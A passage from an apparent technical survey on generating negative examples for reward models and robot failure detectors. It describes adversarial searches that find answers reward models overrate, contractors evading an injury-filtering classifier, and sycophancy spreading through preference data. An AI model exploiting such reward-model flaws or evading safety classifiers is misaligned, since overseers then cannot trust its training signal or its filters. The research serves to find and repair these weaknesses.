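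The same stand-in allowed a strict test of the attack. An answer counted as a success only if the target reward model scored it above the average ordinary answer and the stand-in placed it in roughly the bottom 5 per cent of ordinary answers. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms never succeeded, and neither did taking an answer from a different prompt. Mismatched pairs are therefore easy to produce as negatives but did not expose any error in this reward model.

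Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. The table shows the percentage of the responses they found that the judge rated worse than an ordinary answer, even though the reward model preferred them.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Synonyms, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
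| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 | 13 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

They describe the attack as more than 80 per cent successful, which slightly overstates the human result for the largest model. The human figures come from only about 50 answers per method, but the advantage over synonyms is far too large to be chance.

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the largest Nemotron model to answers without punctuation, and Llama-Nemotron to long answers with random text in the middle. Random corruption could have produced that last kind of answer without any search, but it would not have revealed that Llama-Nemotron rewards such answers, or that the other two models have different faults. The answers found for one reward model hardly transferred to another.

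### Training on what Adv-RM finds

Bukharin and colleagues use the answers their attack finds as the rejected answers in new preference pairs. The preferred answer in each pair is an ordinary answer that the target reward model scores above average for that prompt. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

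They then used the repaired reward models to train language models. The language models' answers kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model before their quality fell. Peak quality was only slightly higher in the test with the stand-in judge, so the main benefit was stability. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed, at 84.0 per cent against 83.3.

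This experiment also directly compared random negatives with searched ones. RRM, one of the competing methods, adds answers to other prompts as extra training examples. It did well, but training was much more stable with the examples Adv-RM found. Bukharin and colleagues note that the two methods can be combined.

Policies did worse when the reward model had trained on many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs, probably because the pairs resemble one another and the model overfits to them. Adv-RM also needs more compute than ordinary training. Two rounds raised the total for the reward model and the policy from 224 to 672 A100 GPU-hours.

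### REFORM

Adv-RM has to train an attacker for every reward model. REFORM, introduced in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), avoids this by using the reward model to steer an existing language model one word at a time. It looks for both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high ones.

To find an underrated good answer, REFORM starts from a language model that follows the desired preferences. At each position this model proposes its five most probable next words, and REFORM picks the word with the lowest value of

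r(answer so far + word) − α log π(word).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(word) is the language model's probability for the word, and α controls how much fluency matters. When α = 1, a word with a score of 1.0 and a probability of 0.6 has a value of 1.51, one with a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.2 has a value of 1.11, and one with a score of −1.0 and a probability of 0.01 has a value of 3.61. REFORM picks the second word because it has the lowest value, and this lowers the score without making the text strange. Scoring an unfinished answer is an approximation, because reward models are trained on complete ones.

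To generate bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a second language model trained on preferences with the labels swapped. This model proposes candidate words, and REFORM picks the one with the highest sum of reward and α log π(word). The resulting answers serve as negative examples, and good answers that the reward model underrates become new preferred examples.

In one case, a response full of misspellings and odd capitals that refused to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while two answers from the dataset that explained how to carry out the attack scored 2.1 and 3.3. In another case, a misspelt answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the dataset's two properly written answers scored 3.4 and 2.8.

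Pathmanathan and Huang search for variants of only the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranks with the most confidence. They keep only the variants that reverse the model's ranking of their pair, add them to the original data and train a new reward model. They then test the new model on answers with added length, capitals, repetition or misspellings. A later version of the paper, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, covers two language models and two datasets, and reports an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent, though not for capitals. The variants that REFORM finds contain much the same kinds of errors as these tests, so the figure may not hold for other errors.

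Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the second dataset fell much further, to 51.5 per cent, close to guessing, when Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued to train the old reward model only on the examples they had found.

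REFORM clearly outperformed random perturbation only at producing good answers with low scores. Random perturbation, apparently done by asking a language model to alter the text, rarely produced these. The two methods were about equally good at producing bad answers with high scores, so someone who only needs negative examples would have gained little from REFORM's search in this experiment. REFORM found more of these bad answers when it could choose among ten or more words, but they were less readable.

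### People as the adversary

Before these methods, people did much of the searching. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model. The model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and the classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. Contractors tried to write about injuries in ways the classifier would miss, and the researchers added these examples to the training data.

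The first round used 1,492 examples that contractors wrote unaided. A language model then paraphrased successful attacks, which gave 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. Each adversarial example replaced an ordinary one, so the training set stayed the same size.

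Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure of the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one of the final classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The injuries that the final classifier missed were also less blatant, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

Adversarial training did not improve results on ordinary text, where there was almost no room for improvement. Of 100,033 ordinary test examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed only two or three of these. A random test of this size could not distinguish the classifiers, yet a person using the tool could make the original one fail in 15 minutes. This is a practical example of the coverage objection, since random samples made an unreliable filter look almost perfect.

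Even after the training, Ziegler and colleagues could still write descriptions of blatant injuries that the final classifier accepted, partly because their tricks differed from the contractors'. They also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier, but failed.

Automated attackers have since become practical for some tasks, as Adv-RM shows. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones, and a reward model learns to detect the errors while the generator learns to hide them. The policy being trained can also serve as the attacker. As it improves, its answers move away from the examples that a fixed reward model was trained on. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several methods that therefore keep updating the reward model alongside the policy.

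### Asking about trajectories that nobody has run

Another way to deal with poor coverage is to invent the outcomes to compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that learns a reward without running any policy.

Two language models, one playing a person with an interest in the task and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features and a likely range for each. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. EARS then draws a value for each feature uniformly from its range to make an imagined trajectory, which has feature totals but no states or actions. A labeller chooses between two such trajectories, for example between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more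 under looser rules.

In the delivery example, EARS could compare 50 metres and no photographs with 50 metres and 40 photographs. It could also include a run of −100 metres, or a fast delivery to the wrong address, as long as a feature records the address. A disturbed policy would never visit most of these combinations. Some are physically impossible, but a preference between two impossible outcomes still restricts the weights.

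EARS also avoids repeating questions. In the version for labels without random errors, it finds the smallest and largest values of w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) among all weights that fit the labels so far. If both values have the same sign, every remaining reward ranks the pair in the same order, and the pair scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two values, and EARS selects the pair with the highest score for labelling. After one label in favour of longer distances, another pair that differs only in distance scores zero. A pair that differs only in photographs scores above zero, because the sign of w₂ is still unknown. EARS considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, which is meant to make them easier for people to judge.

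Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each task. They had a language model label the pairs using a written description of the goals, then measured how well each learned reward ordered 500 real trajectories, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the insulin reward that puts health first, EARS reached 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The gain was smaller where direct writing already worked, for example from 0.79 to 0.89 for the other insulin reward. EARS did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic rewards.

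They also ran EARS with labels from the true reward, but those results are less convincing. The true reward can score only real transitions, so they fitted a substitute that can score imagined trajectories. They fitted it to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation, which gives EARS some information about the test.

No person has labelled imagined trajectories for EARS yet, and we don't know whether people can sensibly compare impossible outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train policies on the learned rewards. If the language models leave the photographs out of the feature list, none of the imagined trajectories can differ in them, and the harm stays as hidden as it was with random noise.

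### What a search can miss

A search finds only the errors that its objective rewards. Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any answer that both overrate. Models trained on similar data may well share such errors. REFORM is limited to words to which its language model assigns high probability. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it finds every kind of failure.

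The number of versions an attack tries also matters. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models and search engines by changing a text step by step. They scored 256 altered versions at each step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 versions of one text. The models looked more robust than they were when the attack tried fewer versions, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the attacker tried many.

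Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. The best results came from a combination that included random typing errors, word changes chosen to raise the score, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text, which supports using noise together with search. Tamber and colleagues add a penalty only when the altered text scores higher than the original. Unlike the ranking loss, this penalty allows the two scores to stay equal when the damage is harmless.

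The engineer also needs a trustworthy label for every answer the search finds, and this is harder to get than with random sampling. Adv-RM gives the second reward model about ten times the weight of the target. If the second model wrongly gives a good answer a low score, the search will favour that answer and the training data will list it as bad. In searches against the two Nemotron models, human judges rated 17 to 21 per cent of the answers found as no worse than the ordinary answer. If the training pairs contain a similar share, roughly one label in five marks an answer as worse when it is equally good or better.

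A language model cannot always safely replace a human judge. On Llama-Nemotron, people confirmed 83 per cent of the finds, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that answers that fool the reward model may also fool the language model judging them. In the injury study, two contractors checked each rewrite in the final test, and a third decided when they disagreed.

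## Weaker learners as a source of worse trajectories

To avoid the inconsistent damage and narrow coverage of random noise, Chen and colleagues' method, S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression), trains several imitators of different quality and uses the weaker ones to generate bad trajectories. The later steps are the same as in SSRR, except that the sigmoid depends on a degradation level instead of ε, with 0 for the strongest imitator and 1 for the weakest.

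### Three ways to weaken an imitator

Every imitator needs its own run of AIRL, the adversarial method that SSRR uses only once. Chen and colleagues made some imitators worse by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, giving its policy and discriminator fewer layers, or adding an L1 penalty to the policy's training. The penalty reduces the return by λ times the sum of the absolute values of the policy network's weights. A large λ pushes many weights to zero and leaves a cruder policy.

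| What varies | Settings, strongest imitator first | Degradation levels |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0, 0.44, 0.78, 1 |
| Network layers | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| L1 penalty λ | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The networks were tiny, with four nodes per layer for HalfCheetah and eight for Ant.

The degradation levels are assumed rather than measured. The level for n demonstrations is (10 − n)/9, so going from ten demonstrations to six counts as 44 per cent of the way to the weakest imitator, even if the robot moves just as well. The sigmoid can fit uneven steps between levels, but it is monotonic, so it cannot fit levels that are in the wrong order. It also has four free parameters and only four demonstration levels to fit, compared with 21 noise levels in SSRR, so it can smooth out little of the error in the estimated returns.

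### Results on two robots

The table gives the average correlation of the learned rewards with the ground truth over five trials, and the return of the final policy. The best demonstrations scored 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant.

| Method | HalfCheetah, correlation | HalfCheetah, return | Ant, correlation | Ant, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
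| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, L1 penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| SSRR with plain AIRL | 0.917 | – | 0.615 | – |

On HalfCheetah, the L1 penalty produced a policy whose return was 2.8 times SSRR's, an improvement of 181 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe the policy as 415 per cent better because they expressed both returns as percentages of the best demonstration's return (644 and 229) and subtracted one from the other.

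On Ant, all three variants scored below even the average demonstration (1,298). Their returns are also suspiciously similar, at about 950. Ant's standard reward includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, and a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot would get roughly that score for standing still.

The correlations predict the returns poorly. With fewer demonstrations, the HalfCheetah reward correlated with the ground truth almost as well as SSRR's did, but the policy trained on it scored 573, compared with 2,853 for SSRR's. As with SSRR, Chen and colleagues used the ground truth to choose which of the five rewards to train on. They give only one return per method, so we can't tell how much of the difference is luck.

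The comparison with plain AIRL is fairer to S3RR, because its imitators did not use Noisy-AIRL either. All three variants had higher correlations than plain SSRR on both robots. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by training the discriminator across all the weakened imitators, to expose it to a wider range of states.

The assumed order was also wrong on Ant. The imitator with a penalty of 10 acted at random, while those with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well. S3RR still treated the imitator with a penalty of 100 as the worst, so any falling sigmoid gives its good runs a lower target than the random runs of the imitator with a penalty of 10. With only five imitators, a person could correct the order by watching a run or two of each, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

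S3RR has to repeat the adversarial training for each extra level, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of levels, whereas SSRR can add a noise level by running its existing policy a few more times. Chen and colleagues doubt that any one way of weakening a learner will suit every task.

### Do weakened imitators answer the objections to noise?

A weakened imitator makes much the same mistake every time it reaches the same state, whereas a noisy policy makes mistakes wherever the random actions happen to fall. If the imitator never learned to recover from a stumble, it will fail there in most of its runs, so its returns should vary less than those of noisy runs, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this. As with noise, the mistakes are not targeted at critical states, and an imitator trained on three demonstrations may handle those states as well as one trained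 on ten.

They also report no imitator that did worse than random, although their own example of behavior that noise fails to produce was a cheetah running backward. There is little reason to expect such an imitator, because AIRL trains every imitator, however weak, to copy a robot that runs forward. Even a penalty strong enough to reduce all the weights to zero would leave a policy that ignores the state, and the robot would probably twitch on the spot.

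### Smaller models and worse prompts

Developers of language models already have plenty of weak learners, because they release most models in several sizes. ALMoST, which Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, introduced, ranks answers by the model and prompt that produced them. The models were versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They had no training as assistants, so each prompt began with a few example conversations. The assumed order was

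1. 30 billion parameters, three specially written examples
2. 30 billion, five standard examples
3. 13 billion, three standard examples
4. 7 billion, three standard examples
5. 7 billion, one standard example.

Kim and colleagues then checked the assumptions behind this order by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model. Out of 160 comparisons, the 30-billion model with standard examples won 39, while the 7-billion model with the specially written examples won 52, so a good prompt mattered more than a fourfold increase in size. The two lowest-ranked models won 12 comparisons each, which suggests that the labels separating them were close to arbitrary.

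They concede that the assumed order is often wrong, so they filtered the pairs before training a reward model. One filter removed evasive answers and most pairs in which the preferred answer was unusually short. Another kept a pair only if a reward model trained on Stack Exchange ranked the two answers in the assumed order. The final reward model matched human choices 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on human comparisons. Without the first filter, accuracy fell to 55.5 per cent, below the 59.4 per cent achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

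*RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) prompts the same model for a harmless answer and then for a harmful one, and labels the first as better. It keeps the two prompts almost identical, often differing in a single word, so that the answers will differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible. The harmful prompt can produce fluent, deliberately bad advice, which rarely comes from noise or from weak models, whose advice is mostly clumsy.

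The model may also ignore the prompt, so the label may be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and adds a step in which the model scores its own answers.

RLCD's experiments show when such a check is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues had the model that wrote the pairs choose the better answer in each, then compared training on these labels with training on the automatic ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the outputs from training on the automatic labels in 76 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the task. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it preferred them in only 36 to 55 per cent. The automatic label was therefore most useful when the available judge was poor, and today's models are much better judges than either of these.

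### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Later work dropped the separate reward model and applied DPO directly to pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is as good as what it already writes. They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before preference training.

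| Preference pairs | Preferred model's own score | Tülu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The original pairs came from much larger models and were judged by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $10,000. Pairs from two small models worked just as well. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "larger is better" on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and using them instead did not raise the average.

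A simpler experiment shows how the model learns from the gap. Geng and colleagues started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Behavioural cloning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, because the model learned that more headings were better but not how many to write. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1.

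They also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in space and α is the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. The student improves, given suitable training, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap,

where α_c belongs to the stronger teacher, α_r to the weaker one and α₀ to the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's existing error. Suppose the student has α₀ = 0.8 and the teachers 0.5 and 0.2, which means accuracies of about 80, 67 and 56 per cent. The left side is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so the student can learn from two worse teachers if the overlap is below 0.135. For a student with α₀ = 0.99, the left side is only 0.006, so a small overlap is enough to cancel the benefit. In high-dimensional spaces, random errors hardly overlap at all. Real language models learn from much the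 same text, so their errors are probably less independent.

Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, Tülu 3's results improved as the average quality gap between the paired models' answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairs made Tülu 3 worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were far better than Tülu 3's own.

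*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that varying the rejected answers while keeping the preferred ones fixed barely changed results, whereas better preferred answers consistently helped. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports a case where the rejected side was clearly important. Further training the model to imitate reasoning by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of reasoning to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 made it better at many tasks. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the preference training raised the score on a coding benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9 and on a mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7, although the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

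The same recipe at first failed for Instella-MoE, a model that sends each word to a few of its many subnetworks. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) traces the failure to a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the subnetworks. During DPO, this mechanism changed the main subnetwork for 54 per cent of words. Switching it off solved the problem, so bad results with strong-and-weak pairs do not always come from the pairs themselves.

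In reasoning tasks, the useful difference between preferred and rejected responses seems to lie mostly in the reasoning steps. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, always using responses from a 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Taking the preferred responses from stronger models steadily improved the trained model's results in science and code but hardly changed its results in mathematics. They then built pairs from a single model and varied only whether the final answers were right. Mathematics accuracy rose from 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 for every combination, including pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Some of the gain evidently does not depend on preferring the response with the correct final answer.

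### What else the pair teaches

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO learns from every difference. Pan and colleagues prove that, if the two answers in each pair are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 60 per cent of its answers, the weaker one in 30 per cent, and they are otherwise identical. The ratio is 2 for answers with bullet points and 0.57 for answers without them, so the odds of bullet points grow by a factor of 3.5 if β = 1. For a model that used them half the time, the share rises to 78 per cent. With β = 0.1 the factor is 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000, and practically every answer has bullet points. Real training stops long before this minimum, but it moves in that direction, as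 the experiment with headings showed.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well such a feature predicts the label. If the stronger model shows it with probability p_c and the weaker one with p_r, a guess based on the feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

For the bullet points, this is 65 per cent, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower it. The equivalent in noisy robot runs is jerky movement. In Curci and colleagues' data, the stronger Qwen3 model wrote the longer answer in about 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 55 per cent in a dataset where a language model had judged answers from many models. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the two models' mathematics answers.

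They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on each kind of data. The judged answers raised its average benchmark score by 4.80 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Other small models showed a similar gap. During training, models given the fixed pairs ranked them correctly much more often than models given the judged pairs did, but improved less on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning the stronger model's style.

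Curci and colleagues tested neither Tülu 3 nor the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best on it, so their result does not refute Geng and colleagues. They also did not test whether removing the style differences improved the results. Instead, they drew answers from nine models in three quality tiers, without a judge, so that no single style always marked the better answer. This raised the average gain for three of four models, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2, but the judged data still gave far better results.

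Some of the unwanted differences are in behaviour rather than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer a factual question correctly and then give in when the user objects. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did this in 12 per cent of cases before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. In its strong-and-weak pairs, the larger Qwen3 model, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, which wrote the rejected answers. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. The weaker model was the better example in this respect, but the labels marked all its answers as worse.

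Nobody could have found the problem by reading the data, because only 11 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely helped. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the student's rate. An engineer can therefore estimate the risk by testing both models before generating any preference pairs. Drawing the answers from many models and having GPT-4.1 judge them cut the increase to less than half of that seen with the full dataset.

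## Failures designed in advance for robots

A weak language model can produce bad answers in seconds, but a weak robot policy has to move a real or simulated arm before anyone can see how it fails. Some engineers therefore choose a failure in advance and disturb a successful run to cause it. Unlike random noise, a designed disturbance produces a known kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object.

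### Why robot recordings mostly show success

Most robot policies learn by imitation, so the people who collect training data keep only the successful runs. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that the resulting shortage of failed runs makes robot reward models too optimistic.

A common method gives frame t of a successful video with T frames a reward of t/T. If every training video shows a success, a model can fit these labels by recognising how far the usual motion has gone. Nothing in the training data teaches it to lower the reward when the arm knocks over a bowl on the way.

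Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on videos from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run policies on real robots and score the results. When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of runs the same way people did in 72 to 77 per cent of cases. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed with people in only 52 to 62 per cent of cases, and guessing would give 50 per cent. In a separate recording, a robot lifted a lid with both hands and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, yet all three models gave high rewards. One of them, ReWiND, had been trained on artificial failures made from successful runs, so artificial negatives do not always prevent this error.

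The researchers then added examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed run improved it by about 10 per cent on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

### How DenseReward makes a run fail

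In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a program that produces failures in a simulator and labels them without human help. Each run starts with an object and a container at random places on a table. A network proposes up to 50 ways to grasp the object, and a motion planner picks one that the arm can carry out safely. The robot then reaches for the object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and places it. The simulator's measurements show when each phase begins. Lifting, for example, begins when the object leaves the table.

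The program makes a run fail by disturbing one part of this sequence. The table lists each disturbance, the reward over the course of the run, and the check the run must pass.

| Outcome | Disturbance | Reward | Check | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | Rises to the end | Object leaves the table and ends near the container | 2,303 |
| Collision | Planner ignores obstacles | Rises until the impact, then decays | Robot hits something and does not lift the object | 2,511 |
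| Missed grasp | Shift in the grasp target | Rises until the failed grasp, then decays | Object hardly moves or turns | 2,603 |
| Fall | Random rotations during the move phase | Rises until the drop, then decays | Robot first holds the object well above the table | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Small Gaussian noise in the joints at every step | A scaled-down version of the success curve | – | 2,514 |
| Recovery | A collision, then a new path | Drops at the collision, then climbs again | A failed attempt, then a success | 255 |

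The checks are necessary because a disturbance does not always cause the intended failure. A gripper that aims slightly to one side may still pick up the object, and without the checks the program would label a good grasp as a miss. Instead, it discards such runs and tries again with a new scene or disturbance. This avoids the unverified failure labels that were so harmful in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

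Shifting the grasp target introduces the disturbance at a critical state, and the reward curve penalises only the steps that follow. If a robot carries a cup most of the way and then drops it, its approach and grasp still receive credit, whereas a single label on the whole run would penalise those good steps too.

Jitter is ordinary random noise, and it makes up a fifth of the simulated runs. Fang and colleagues treat these runs as clumsy executions with a reduced reward, not as outright failures. Recovery makes up only 2 per cent, although it is the only case where the reward has to fall and then rise again.

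### What DenseReward gains from the failures

Fang and colleagues added about 14,000 runs from other collections, including 2,986 recordings of real robots, and used the whole set to train and test a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The model takes the instruction, the current image and two earlier images as input. It outputs a one-word status, such as "miss", and a progress score between 0 and 1.

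The next table shows the average difference between the predicted score and the researchers' reward curve, so lower is better. RoboReward is an earlier robot reward model, and Robometer learns from comparisons between runs.

| Model | All test data | Real robots | The new simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 | 0.081 |
| DenseReward, trained without failures | 0.131 | – | – |
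| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.230 | 0.484 | 0.185 |
| DenseReward's base model, untrained on this task | 0.289 | 0.532 | 0.285 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 | 0.328 |

This test favours DenseReward, because the other models never trained on these curves. Even without failures in its training data, DenseReward's error was well below RoboReward's. About two-thirds of the full model's lead over RoboReward therefore doesn't depend on the failures, and probably comes from having trained on this kind of data and curve. Including the failures still cut the error by 38 per cent. But failures make up more than half of the full dataset, so the model without them probably trained on much less data.

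In a simulated control test, a robot repeatedly chose the movement with the highest predicted score. With DenseReward, its gripper came within 0.229 of the target object on average, compared with 0.267 for the best competitor. The test mostly measures reaching, which requires little knowledge of failure.

Fang and colleagues added DenseReward's score to an existing reinforcement learning method on a real robot arm. Success rose from 60 to 80 per cent for stacking cups and from 40 to 70 per cent for putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes and could be due to chance. They did not test the arm with a version of DenseReward trained without failures, so it is unknown how much the designed failures contributed to these results.

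### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

A simulator may get the physics of a slipping object wrong. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) instead starts from real robots' failures. It transfers the motion from a recorded failure, the donor, into a recorded success, the host. A world model then generates a video of the result.

The researchers first train the world model further on successful and failed recordings of the task. Vision-language models mark when each failure starts and ends, and the program matches it with a successful recording at the same step of the task. The program attaches the failed motion to the arm's position at that moment in the successful recording and smooths the joins. It can also shift the place where the failure happens. The world model then generates about three seconds of video from the successful recording's first image and the altered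 motion. In one example, the robot in the failed recording drops a reel of electronic parts outside a bin. The successful recording shows the robot holding a blue reel in a different arrangement, and in the generated video the blue reel falls onto the table.

The label depends on what the generated video shows, regardless of what the donor did. Of 108 transfers, 69 reproduced the donor's failure, six showed a different one, and 33 gave no usable failure clip. Copying the donor's label would have been wrong or doubtful in more than a third of cases. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026), which also builds failures from successful demonstrations, discards 41.9 per cent of its generated runs.

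Santhosh and colleagues used the 75 clips to train a failure detector, not a reward model. The two-armed robot had to pick up reels, pass them from one arm to the other and stack them. Every detector in the table trained on the same 66 real episodes and was tested on 74 episodes from a separate recording session. Average precision summarises how well a detector's scores separate failing moments from normal ones.

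| | Real data, equal shares | Real data, more normal moments | Real and generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing moments in training | 105 | 105 | 233 |
| Normal moments in training | 105 | 525 | 233 |
| Failures detected, of 36 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Average precision | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Clean episodes with a false alarm, of 41 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The generated clips more than doubled the number of failing moments, so the comparison does not control for the amount of data. Using more normal moments and training for longer also raised average precision by 0.10, as much as the generated clips did, without adding any failures. The absence of false alarms is less certain, because Santhosh and colleagues corrected or excluded some test labels after inspecting false positives.

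They repeated the comparison on three tasks from another dataset, with two sizes of vision-language model. Accuracy improved in five of the six combinations. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 84.4 to 97.0 per cent on a task with a drawer, but stayed at 58.5 per cent on placing tubes in a rack.

### Disturbing the gripper or the hand

World models also need examples of failure. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that existing world models follow the commanded actions less accurately in failed runs than in successful ones. To train their own model, HF-WM, they take successful runs and change what the gripper does.

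| Gripper in the original clip | Disturbance |
|---|---|
| Closes and stays closed | Opens again |
| Closes, then opens | Stays closed |
| Opens and stays open | Closes again, or never opens |
| Opens, then closes | Stays open |

The program sometimes moves or rotates the hand instead, and always does so if the gripper neither opens nor closes. The offset grows smoothly from zero, and the program rejects any path that the arm's joints cannot follow. Half of the clips remain undisturbed.

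Nobody has filmed what would happen after these changes, so the model has no correct video to copy. Instead, it generates four videos for each list of actions and learns from two scores. One measures whether the robot in the video moves as commanded. The network that produces this score was trained on pairs with the same real video but different actions, to score the actions closer to the real motion higher. Each pair also has a target for the size of the difference, which is zero if the difference would not be visible.

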